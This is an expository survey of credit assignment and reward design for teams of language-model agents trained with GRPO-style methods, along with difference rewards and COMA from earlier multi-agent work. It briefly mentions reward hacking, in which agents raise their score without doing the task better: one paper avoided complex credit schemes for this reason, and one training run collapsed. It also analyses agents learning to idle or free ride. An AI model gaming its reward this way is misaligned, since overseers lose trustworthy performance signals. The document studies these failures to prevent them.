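*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, November 2026) compares whole teams with one another. Each team is four copies of one small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. The agents work at the same time and can message each other when they choose. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and every token a team's members write gets that team's group-relative advantage.

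The team reward is 1 for success, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 that grows with the share of its token allowance the team uses. The penalty lowers every agent's reward by the same amount, so an agent that writes less gains no more than its teammates do. An agent that writes nothing reduces the penalty by at most 0.0625. If each agent lost reward only for its own tokens, it would again face a private penalty, as in the costly game.

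In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list. After 200 updates, teams trained on the shared reward solved 93% of new problems. Jha and colleagues also trained control teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, and these solved 13%. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so more and more agents in the control waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether.

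This control changed the comparison as well as the reward. It compared each agent with all 32 agents working on the same problem, including its three teammates. An agent whose message made all three teammates succeed would raise its own baseline by 3/32, or about 0.09 before division by the standard deviation. Sharing therefore slightly hurt the agent that did it. The missing reward for helping probably accounts for most of the failure, but the comparison also discouraged sharing.

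The result depends on the task. In a second task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit, each in its own copy. Individual rewards did about as well as the shared reward, even though only the first agent to reach the exit earned anything. Any agent could find the exit alone, and reports of dead ends from the others made that easier. Jha and colleagues ran only one training run per condition, so small differences between conditions should carry little weight, but the gap between 93% and 13% is large.

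Another of their controls trained the model to imitate everything that successful teams did and ignored the failed teams. This is close to a policy gradient on success with no baseline, so its average update should point in roughly the same direction as with a baseline. It reached 35% on the number task. Part of the shortfall is plausibly noise, since the model imitates the useless messages of winning teams along with the useful ones and never learns from failures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the team-reward version also penalized token use and divided by the standard deviation.

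Teams with a leader can use the same scheme. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) trains a lead agent and its sub-agents together, applying the same group-relative advantage to every agent and token in a rollout. The paper's reason is that complex credit assignment may lead to reward hacking, in which agents raise their score without doing the task better. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) instead calculates separate group-relative advantages for the main agent and the sub-agent, because the main agent may call the sub-agent twice in one rollout and five times in the next.

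### Comparing outputs that start from the same place

GRPO assumes that every rollout in a group starts from the same place. This holds for a single agent answering a question and for a team's first move, but not for an agent that acts later. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a problem solver that passes its reasoning to a code executor. Two attempts at the same mathematics problem can give the executor quite different inputs, so a good executor given bad reasoning may look worse than a poor one given good reasoning.

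Suppose agent 2 sees whether agent 1 worked before it chooses, and both work half the time. The average reward over all rollouts is 0.6. Compared with that average, agent 2's average advantage after agent 1 has worked is $+0.3$ for working and $+0.1$ for idling. Training still favours working, even though idling has a positive advantage. Agent 2's probabilities must add up to 1, so only the 0.2 difference between the two advantages affects the expected update. If the trainer compares only rollouts in which agent 1 worked, the advantages become $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. The difference is the same, but the variance of the update is about a fifth lower.

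With the finer comparison, the two actions also cannot both have positive average advantages, as they did in the runs where Chung and colleagues' agents settled on the worse action.

It is difficult to find several rollouts that share a history. If the trainer runs four complete attempts in parallel, they diverge after the first output. From the second turn on, each prompt is unique, so each group contains only one rollout. The group's average reward is then that rollout's own reward, which makes its advantage zero.

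*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by branching. Its method, AT-GRPO, groups outputs by task, agent and turn. On its turn, an agent writes four candidate outputs from the same prompt. The trainer scores all four, computes their advantages within that group, and continues the task with the best one. The next agent then does the same. With two agents and four turns, this takes 32 outputs, as many as four complete attempts would. Continuing from all four candidates each time would produce $4^8 = 65{,}536$ endings.

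Zhao and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on the same kinds of two-agent team, using a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Tasks solved (%) | Untrained team | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 16 | 30 | 96 |
| Plan-Path (route finding) | 71 | 96 | 93 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
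| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 |

Ordinary GRPO left the teams worse than untrained ones at programming and on both mathematics tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to bias from averaging over different situations. The advantage is a biased measure of how good one output was, since it also reflects what the agent had to work with. But the expected update is unbiased, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, because the rest of the average still comes from other rollouts. Noise is more likely to have caused the harm. The table doesn't isolate the effect of grouping either, because AT-GRPO also changes which outputs the team builds on.

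Continuing with the best candidate gives the next agent less practice at stepping in for an idle partner, which is where its work would help most. Suppose an agent works half the time and the scores reliably identify work. The best of four candidates is then a working one 94% of the time, so the next agent sees an idle partner in only 6% of its training situations instead of 50%.

AT-GRPO also scores candidates immediately, before teammates act on them. Zhang proves that comparing actions from a restored state gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect on the final reward if each alternative then plays out under the same rules. An immediate score leaves out how an output affects teammates later.

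In the programming teams, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. Each agent's reward is the team's score (how many reference tests the program passes) plus a score for its own job. The tester's own score depends on whether a known correct program passes its tests. As the published algorithm is written, the trainer scores the tester's four candidates against the same program. The team's score is then identical for all four and cancels when they are compared, as the shared success did between teammates, leaving only the tester's own score. A test that checks almost nothing would do well on that score. The team reward therefore gave testers little reason to write thorough tests, though the programming results don't suggest that they stopped trying.

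Comparing each result with the whole training batch avoids the search for matching histories. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* does this by normalising over all the experience in the batch, whatever the task. Differences in task difficulty then add to the noise, because an agent that idles on an easy task can score above the average while one that works on a hard task scores below it. The paper also considers training one agent at a time with the earlier agents' outputs held fixed. That would make the comparison fair again, but each agent would need its own set of rollouts, and the agents couldn't adapt to each other during training.

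### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot avoids dividing credit between agents by training only one of them. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes this agent as a coordinator that creates sub-agents and gives them parts of a task to do in parallel. The sub-agents are fixed copies from earlier in the model's training, and their outputs count as observations, like web search results. The report explains that a correct or incorrect final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did.

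The coordinator's baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, so this is an ordinary group comparison with a single learner. The sub-agents are frozen and can't learn to idle, but the coordinator can learn not to use them. The Kimi Team call this serial collapse and counter it with an extra reward for creating sub-agents. That reward can lead the coordinator to create many sub-agents without dividing the work usefully, so the team add another reward for subtasks that the sub-agents finish. Because both extra rewards change what the coordinator is rewarded for, the team reduce them to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the result of the task.

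The swarm scored 79.0% on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, compared with 72.7% for the same model working alone. On BrowseComp, which tests hard web searches, the swarm scored 78.4%, while the single agent scored 60.6%, or 74.9% when it could discard old material from its context. These results are evidence that the swarm works, but not that freezing the sub-agents was the better choice, because neither comparison was between frozen and trained sub-agents.

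In the two-agent example, suppose agent 2 is frozen at working half the time. Agent 1 then has to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 40%, which takes 10 rollouts of each action, and its task stays that easy because its partner never improves. But the team can't succeed more than 80% of the time, whereas two agents that both learned to work would reach 90%. Moonshot has kept this approach so far. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page, which covers the newer K3 model, still credits the same training method for a swarm of up to 300 sub-agents.

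## How averaging and normalisation produce idle teammates

Besides subtracting an average reward, developers often average the update over an agent's tokens and a dialogue's turns, and divide the advantages by a standard deviation. Dividing by the number of turns can favour idling even when every agent gets the full team reward. Using one standard deviation for agents with very different jobs can make training so unstable that an agent stops contributing to the team's work.

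### The lazy agent before language models

In Sunehag and colleagues' grid games, the lazy player shared one learner with its more useful partner. Giving each player its own learner caused a different problem, because players often earned reward for things a teammate had done out of their sight.

Their solution, value decomposition, learns a value for each player's action and trains these values to add up to the value of the joint action:

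$$Q(h_1,h_2,a_1,a_2) \approx Q_1(h_1,a_1)+Q_2(h_2,a_2),$$

where $h_i$ is what player $i$ has observed and $a_i$ is its action. Each player then picks the action with the highest value of its own, which also maximises the sum. In the costless game, if both agents work half the time, the best fit values working 0.4 above idling for each agent. The true gain is 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the partner, so the fit is inexact, but it ranks the actions correctly.

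Value decomposition did much better overall than either alternative across seven tasks, but it didn't always prevent laziness. In one task, two players fetched items through a single corridor, scoring 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and taking turns was the best strategy. One player still became lazy when each had its own network, but they learned the task perfectly when they shared network weights and each player's role was labelled.

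### A planner that ends up working alone

Language-model teams can fail in a similar way, even though their agents take turns and an idle agent leaves its partner with less to build on. Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, split mathematical reasoning between a planner, which breaks down the problem and comments on progress, and a reasoning agent, which does the calculations. In the version with several turns, both agents are the same model with different instructions. The training rule is GRPO with two extra averages, one over the tokens in each turn and one over the turns in each dialogue. Leaving out the limits on update size, a rollout contributes

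$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|y_t|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y_t|} A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{t,j}),$$

where $A$ is the rollout's advantage, $T$ its number of turns, and $y_{t,j}$ the $j$-th of the $|y_t|$ tokens that the agent writes in turn $t$.

In Wan and colleagues' main run, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%. In runs with different limits on the length and number of turns, the model repeated itself endlessly or returned nothing after a few turns.

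Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to every token in a step and recording how much this changed the model's predictions for the next step. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 training steps, the team's reward collapsed to zero.

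In one example, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner did the whole calculation, overlooked the second E and got 2520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent submitted 2520. The right answer is 1260, and recounting the letters would have caught the mistake.

The effect on accuracy is less clear than the effect on influence. Zhang and colleagues report that the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. Wan and colleagues report the same two scores for the same model, but their 75.0% comes from a single untrained model reasoning step by step, and their 74.4% comes from a single-turn team with separate weights. If Zhang and colleagues copied these numbers, the drop doesn't measure the effect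 of multi-turn training.

They also tried telling the planner to leave the final calculation to its partner, and telling the reasoning agent never to return a blank response. The team scored 75.6%. This narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

Some idleness in these teams is closer to free riding by incentive than to laziness in the strict sense. Wan and colleagues also trained planners that could split a problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on with an empty plan. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon settled on the empty plan, which avoided penalties for bad formatting, while one with 8 billion learned to vary its choice with the problem's difficulty. If the small planner's plans rarely helped, passing the problem on did earn it more reward.

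### What dividing by the number of turns does

Zhang and colleagues trace the reasoning agent's laziness to the factor $1/T$. Take two dialogues that share their opening turns and end with the same reward, but differ in length. Let $Z_S$ and $Z_L$ be what a given turn contributes to the update in the short and the long dialogue before the division. The contributions after it are $g_S = Z_S/T_S$ and $g_L = Z_L/T_L$, so

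$$\frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\lVert g_L\rVert} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{\lVert Z_S\rVert}{\lVert Z_L\rVert}.$$

Their theorem is that the short dialogue gets the larger update unless $\lVert Z_L\rVert$ is at least $T_L/T_S$ times $\lVert Z_S\rVert$. Suppose one dialogue has two turns and the other eight, and the two contributions were equal before the division. The weight on each turn is then:

| | Two turns | Eight turns |
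|---|---|---|
| Both succeed (advantage +0.5) | +0.25 | +0.0625 |
| Both fail (advantage −0.5) | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

When both succeed, training reinforces the choices in the short dialogue four times as strongly. An agent that returns blanks or merely summarises tends to end the dialogue early, so it benefits. In the first 20 training steps, Zhang and colleagues found that dialogues with lazy behaviour did have fewer turns on average. (Easy problems might explain some of this, since they need fewer turns and the planner can often solve them alone.)

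When both dialogues fail, the division favours the long one. Zhang and colleagues' inequality implies that the short dialogue gets the larger update, which is a larger penalty when the advantage is negative. They argue the opposite, that training penalises the short dialogue less and so favours it in this case too.

Work on the similar practice of dividing by the number of tokens supports this correction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among incorrect ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports a consistent pattern on 100 school mathematics problems, where wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct answers stayed at about 212. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both successes and failures produced longer outputs than training on successes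 alone.

### When the division favours idling

GRPO trains on successes and failures together, so the two effects partly cancel. In a simple case, the division can't make idling the favoured choice at all. Suppose the reasoning agent works with probability $p$. The dialogue lasts $T_w$ turns if it works and $T_i$ if it idles, and the team succeeds with probability $s_w$ or $s_i$. With the average reward as the baseline, the agent's expected update is

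$$p(1-p)(s_w-s_i)\left[\frac{1-p}{T_w}+\frac{p}{T_i}\right].$$

The bracketed term is positive for any lengths, so training favours working whenever working helps. The number of turns affects only how fast the agent learns.

This changes when the average includes rollouts that began differently. Take the earlier version of the costless game in which agent 2 sees whether agent 1 worked before choosing, and call agent 1 the planner. Measured against the overall average of 0.6, agent 2's advantage after a working planner was $+0.3$ for working and $+0.1$ for idling. Now suppose the dialogue lasts eight turns if agent 2 works and two if it idles:

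$$\frac{+0.3}{8} = +0.0375 \quad\text{(works)}, \qquad \frac{+0.1}{2} = +0.05 \quad\text{(idles)}.$$

Training pushes agent 2 towards idling whenever working would make the dialogue more than three times as long, even though working would also raise the team's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9.

After the planner idles, agent 2's advantages are $+0.1$ for working and $-0.5$ for idling, and dividing each by a positive number cannot reverse their order. If both choices left the team below its average, the division would penalise the shorter dialogue more, which could encourage agents to prolong hopeless attempts.

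The division produces laziness mainly after good plans, when the planner has already done enough to put the team above average. This is consistent with a team in which the planner gradually takes over. The bias also depends on failures elsewhere in the group, which lower the average. If agent 2 learned to work after every idle planner, the average would rise to at least 0.7, so idling after a good plan would no longer beat it and the division could no longer favour idling.

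Agents can also become lazy when the training algorithm discards more of the updates from failures than from successes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates per response instead of per token. Successes then dominate the updates, and responses get steadily shorter. ReMA clips updates per turn, so it may have a similar problem.

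The average over tokens deserves suspicion too. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bias from turns is much the stronger of the two, because a dialogue has far fewer turns than tokens. But the size of the bias depends on the ratio between the two lengths being compared. Eight turns against two is a ratio of 4, while a 200-token calculation against a one-token blank is a ratio of 200. In a successful rollout, the blank's only token gets the full weight of its turn, while each token of the calculation gets a two-hundredth. (The push on the whole output differs by less than this, since the calculation's 200 small updates partly add up.)

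### Repairing the update

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAMR, changes ReMA in three ways. It removes the division by turns but keeps the average over tokens, adds credit for influence, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier outputs and start again.

The method estimates a step's influence during training with little compute by removing the step from the history and measuring how the probability of the next step changes. It averages the result over steps with nearly the same meaning in other rollouts, so the estimate depends less on wording. The printed formula subtracts in the order that would reward steps for having little influence. This is presumably a mistake, since the reasoning agent's influence rose when it was trained with this method.

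A restart earns credit if discarding the earlier outputs makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and loses credit in the opposite cases. The influence and restart credits are each weighted at 0.1 and used alongside the ordinary advantage.

Removing the division corrects a bias in how training optimises the team reward. The influence credit instead changes what the agent is rewarded for, because it depends on the agent's own output. A step can have a lot of influence by sending the partner in the wrong direction, although the credit's small weight limits how much an agent gains from that.

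The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues left out one change at a time, used a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Problems solved (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 48.6 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR, still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Dr. MAMR, no influence credit | 13.3 | 52.5 | 45.3 |
| Dr. MAMR, no restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
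| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 52.3 |

The version without influence credit comes closest to showing the effect of removing only the division. It did slightly better than ReMA on two of the three tests and the same on the third, but was still worse than a single agent on all three. The gain over ReMA may not come from removing the division, because this version could still restart, and Zhang and colleagues had prepared the model for restarts with extra training examples.

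Restoring the division while keeping the other changes lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, so the division does seem to matter. But AIME has only 30 problems and AMC 40, so a few problems account for much of the difference on those benchmarks. The ablations also don't report how idle the reasoning agent was in each version, only accuracy, so the link between the division and laziness is supported mostly by the theory.

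Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. Training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attributed to reward hacking. But their published formula adds the score to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities instead of to the advantage, so the collapse is weak evidence against scoring turns in general.

### A common average or one for each agent

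Dividing by the standard deviation is less likely to cause laziness, because it scales every rollout in a group by the same factor and so can't favour the group's short dialogues over its long ones. Liu and colleagues point out that it does give more weight to questions that the team nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But if working helps on every question, reweighting the questions can't make idling the better choice.

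Problems start when agents act in different rollouts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three-agent search teams in *Dr. MAS*. A verifier decides whether the team has enough evidence. If not, it calls a search agent. Once there is enough, an answer agent writes the reply. The search agent therefore tends to act when questions are hard, and the rewards it receives may differ greatly from the team's overall rewards.

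Suppose the team succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a question, and the search agent acts in only two of them, one success and the one failure. The common mean is 0.9 and the common standard deviation 0.3. Over the search agent's own two attempts, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Its advantages are then:

| | After the success | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Common mean and deviation | +0.33 | −3 |
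| The agent's own mean and deviation | +1 | −1 |

With the common numbers, the search agent gets one huge penalty and one tiny reward. Feng and colleagues prove that the average squared size of an agent's update is multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

apart from a correction term that they argue is usually small. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the common mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those of agent $k$. In the example the factor is $(0.25+0.16)/0.09\approx 4.6$. With the agent's own numbers it is always 1.

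The choice of mean affects only the noise, since either mean is a baseline, while the choice of standard deviation affects the size of the agent's update steps. Neither choice gives an agent a reason to idle, but large, erratic updates can still harm training, as they did in the teams of nine that Ben-Gal and Tong trained.

Dr. MAS gives each agent its own mean and standard deviation. The table shows average scores with ordinary GRPO and then with Dr. MAS:

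| Task and model size | One shared model | A separate model for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.5 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 57.8 → 62.3 | 58.1 → 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | 34.8 → 36.7 | 34.5 → 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | 41.5 → 42.5 | 28.0 → 43.8 |

The score of 28.0 comes from a team that had stopped searching. Its search agent's updates grew until the computation returned invalid numbers, and the team learned never to call that agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the large updates. It may have been sensible for the verifier to avoid a search agent that training had damaged. Either way, the team performed worse, and the reward had not encouraged any agent to stop searching.

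On this task, the score rose from 28.0 to 39.1 when each agent had only its own mean, to 42.9 when each had only its own standard deviation, and to 43.8 when each had both. The step size therefore seems to have mattered more than the baseline.

Most of the other gains are between 2 and 5 points. The explanation is less convincing for mathematics, where a solver and a verifier alternate, so they act about equally often and should receive similar rewards. If every agent acts exactly once per rollout, each agent's mean and standard deviation equal the team's, so Dr. MAS is the same as ordinary GRPO. Under Dr. MAS, a lazy agent in the costless game would still get positive credit whenever its partner succeeds alone.

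### One set of weights for every role

If two agents share weights, see the same things and have no role labels, they have the same probability $p$ of working, so one can't settle into working while the other idles. In the costless game, their two updates add up to $2p(1-p)(0.6-0.4p)$, so training leads both to work.

In the costly game, with each agent maximising its own payoff, the combined update is

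$$2p(1-p)(0.3-0.4p).$$

With shared weights, training raises the probability of working, $p$, when it is below 0.75 and lowers it when it is above, so both agents settle at working three quarters of the time. With separate parameters this point was unstable, and one agent ended up doing all the work. Each agent earns 0.55 on average with shared weights, for a total of 1.1, the same as with one worker and one free rider. Sharing weights makes the outcome fairer, but the pair still earns less than the 1.2 it would get if both always worked.

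Role labels bring back the split between a working agent and an idle one. A model can learn to calculate when its instructions label it the planner and to return blanks when they label it the reasoning agent. This happened in ReMA, where both agents share every weight. Labels are often necessary, though. In one of Sunehag and colleagues' games, two players had to pass each other in a narrow corridor, and players with shared weights did better when they had labels.

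Sharing weights also means that updating one agent changes the other. Wan and colleagues found that this sped up learning on a small set of 133 problems. It caused trouble in another of Sunehag and colleagues' games, because apples were worth ten times as much when one player ate them as when the other did, and a single network had to learn both scales.

It also makes the choice of standard deviation more consequential. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two agents' expected updates before the division. With separate weights, training settles where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both zero, and dividing them by different positive numbers doesn't move that point. With shared weights, it settles where

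$$\frac{g_1}{\sigma_1}+\frac{g_2}{\sigma_2}=0,$$

which can hold when the agents pull in opposite directions. If writing briefly helps the planner but hurts the reasoning agent, for example, the two standard deviations help to decide how brief the shared model becomes. Giving each agent its own standard deviation can then change what the team learns as well as how steadily it learns.

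## Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

When one agent idles and its partner succeeds alone, comparing whole rollouts can still give the idler positive credit. A *difference reward* avoids this by subtracting from the team's reward what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a fixed default action or been absent. If the default is idling, an idler gets zero, however well its partner does.

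The idea comes from NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which individual rewards would lead many independent learners to maximise a joint objective. They required that an agent's reward agree with the joint objective and that the agent be able to learn from it.

### Factored and learnable rewards

Write $z$ for the joint action, $G(z)$ for the joint objective and $g_i(z)$ for agent $i$'s reward. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, call rewards *factored* if

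$$g_i(z) > g_i(z') \iff G(z) > G(z')$$

whenever $z$ and $z'$ differ only in what agent $i$ does. A factored reward therefore ranks an agent's actions exactly as the joint objective does, with the others' actions fixed. Team reward is factored because it is $G$ itself. In the costly game, an agent's own payoff isn't factored with respect to the pair's total, because idling beside a working partner raises the first and lowers the second.

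If all rewards are factored and no agent can gain by changing its own action, no single agent's change can improve the joint result, although two agents changing together might still improve it.

A weaker condition requires only that any change that raises every agent's reward also raises the joint objective. Wolpert and Tumer warn that systems can meet this condition and still end up at the worst possible result. The equal split of the success reward is an example if the joint objective is the sum of the two agents' rewards. Raising both rewards must raise their sum, so the condition holds, but training leads both agents to idle. The sum is then 0.1, compared with 0.3 if both work and 0.4 if one does.

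The second requirement is *learnability*, which Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define as a ratio of signal to noise. For two actions $a$ and $a'$, it is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g_i\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[g_i\mid a']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{average over actions of } \mathrm{Var}(g_i\mid \text{action})}}.$$

Learnability is the ratio of how much an agent's choice affects its reward to how much that reward varies for other reasons. A team reward is factored, meaning that an action that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's, but it becomes less learnable as the team grows.

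### Two ways to subtract

Subtracting anything that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action leaves the ranking of its actions unchanged. The *Wonderful Life Utility* subtracts the result with the agent's action replaced by a default $c_i$:

$$\mathrm{WLU}_i(z) = G(z) - G(c_i, z_{-i}),$$

where $z_{-i}$ is what the other agents do. The name refers to the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would be without him. The *Aristocrat Utility* subtracts an average over the agent's possible actions instead. If $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy,

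$$\mathrm{AU}_i(z) = G(z) - \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,G(a, z_{-i}).$$

In the costless game with a working partner, a worker's Wonderful Life Utility is $0.9-0.7=0.2$ if the default is idling, and an idler's is 0. If the agent works half the time, its Aristocrat Utility is $+0.1$ for working and $-0.1$ for idling. Under both utilities, working scores 0.2 more than idling.

When both agents work half the time, the average gap between working and idling is 0.4 under every reward in the table below, so the learnability differs only because of noise:

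| Learnability of agent 1's reward | From the actual outcome | From the success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Wonderful Life Utility (default: idle) | 0.97 | 2.83 |
| Aristocrat Utility | 1.00 | 4.00 |

In the first column, the trainer subtracts the expected counterfactual result from the actual success or failure. This reduces noise only slightly, because most of the noise in a team of two comes from luck in the task. In the second column, the trainer knows each joint action's chance of success and uses that chance instead of the outcome. Only the partner's choices then cause noise, and subtracting the counterfactual removes much of it.

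### A difference reward inherits its incentives

An idler's zero looks like a cure for free riding, but whether idling pays depends on what a worker gets. That depends on the function from which the trainer computes the difference:

| Function | Worker's reward beside a worker | Worker's reward beside an idler |
|---|---|---|
| Team success | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Team success, then charge the worker 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
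| Sum of both payoffs | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The idler gets 0 in every case. If the trainer computes the difference from team success and then subtracts each worker's own effort, a worker beside another worker gets $-0.1$. Idling therefore still earns 0.1 more than working, the same margin as when each agent maximised its own payoff. The margin is unchanged because the difference reward subtracts 0.7 from both the idler's unearned 0.7 and the worker's 0.9.

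The difference reward computed from summed payoffs is $1.2-1.1=+0.1$, which favors working. If the cost of working rises to 0.5, the pair does better with one agent idle, and the second worker's difference reward correctly falls to $-0.1$.

In a policy gradient, the subtracted term is a baseline and doesn't change the expected update. A difference reward can therefore help a lazy agent, but it can't correct an incentive to free ride that is already in the reward function it is computed from.

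### Tests with many agents

The advantage over team reward is much larger in big groups. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer had 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors was worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors, and the joint objective was the sum of the seven nights' values.

When a night's visitors split its value equally, the joint result got worse as the agents learned, because this reward can encourage an agent to attend even when its attendance lowers the night's value. For example, a seventh visitor receives an equal share of 0.31, although its arrival lowers the night's value by 0.03. The difference reward gives that visitor $-0.03$ instead.

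Agents trained with difference rewards reached the best result. Agents trained with team reward also reached it, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night counted towards the objective, agents with team reward took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long as those with difference rewards.

Tumer and Wolpert also tested the Aristocrat Utility on a different problem, in which each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group so that the group's errors would cancel out. With 100 devices, agents trained on the team reward struggled to learn, while those trained on the Aristocrat Utility did best, beating a simple search algorithm. Their lead over the search algorithm grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of 20 at 1,000.

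### COMA: estimating the counterfactual with a critic

In these problems the trainer could calculate the joint result for any set of actions, but usually a trainer only sees the result of the actions the agents took. It could rerun a simulator with one agent's action changed, but that takes an extra run for each agent, and some environments can't return to an earlier state.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced COMA, which estimates the missing results instead. It trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the total reward still to come, $Q(s,u)$, from the state $s$ and the joint action $u$. Agent $i$'s advantage is

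$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u)-\sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid\tau_i)\,Q\big(s,(a,u_{-i})\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is what the agent has seen and done so far. This is the Aristocrat Utility with a learned prediction in place of $G$. The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and predicts a value for each action open to agent $i$. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

Earlier work had mostly avoided the Aristocrat Utility because it changes as the agent learns. Working beside a working partner is worth $+0.1$ to an agent that works half the time but only $+0.02$ to one that works 90% of the time. This is a problem for methods that learn a value for each action and then choose actions based on those values, because the values and the policy keep changing each other. A policy gradient doesn't have this problem, because the part that changes is only a baseline.

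COMA can reduce noise substantially if its critic is accurate. When both agents in the costless game work half the time, every COMA update for agent 1 favours working, by 0.05 or 0.15 depending on what its partner does. The variance of these updates is 0.0025, compared with 0.04 when the trainer uses the same baseline with actual outcomes.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. They restricted each agent's view to its unit's firing range, which cut the win rate of a hand-written strategy from 98% to 66% in battles of five marines. All agents received the same reward, based on damage, kills and victory. Each method had 35 training runs on each type of battle:

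| Battles won (%) | Hand-written strategy | Separate critics (better version) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of the counterfactual baseline. Both methods use a central critic for joint actions, but the ordinary baseline is predicted from the state alone, so teammates' choices still affect the advantage. COMA gains 4 to 10 points. Some of that gain may come from using one network for both terms, since their shared errors cancel. In the mixed battles, even COMA won less often than the hand-written strategy.

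### When the critic is wrong

An inaccurate baseline adds noise but no bias. But the first term in COMA's advantage is also a prediction, and it depends on the agent's own action. Suppose the critic has rarely seen both agents work and predicts a success rate of 0.65 for that case instead of 0.9, while correctly predicting 0.7 when one agent idles and the other works. Working then looks worse than idling when the agent's partner works. Training pushes the agent towards idling, and the error can last because the agents then work together even less often.

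COMA's critic has another problem when agents see only part of the game. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes a critic based only on the true state as incorrect in that setting. Agents act on what they remember, so the state alone doesn't determine what they will do next.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed learning the reward function instead. A critic partly learns from its own predictions of later rewards, which keep changing during training. Predicting the reward for the current step is ordinary regression on observed rewards. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, uses the true reward function if the trainer knows it. A second version, Dr.ReinforceR, learns a reward network $R_\psi$ and computes

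$$\Delta R_i = r-\sum_b \pi_i(b\mid s)\,R_\psi\big(s,(b,a_{-i})\big).$$

The first term is the reward $r$ that the team actually received, so in a one-step task an error in the network affects only the baseline. If the network has the same error as the critic above, working still scores 0.2 higher than idling on average.

Castellini and colleagues ran each method ten times on two tasks in a ten-by-ten grid. In one, rovers spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other, predators tried to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With three rovers, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned good policies. With more rovers, both fell short, though Dr.ReinforceR still did better than COMA, and Dr.Reinforce with the true reward function continued to do well. On the predator task, Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce at every team size. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that simply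 learned from the team reward.

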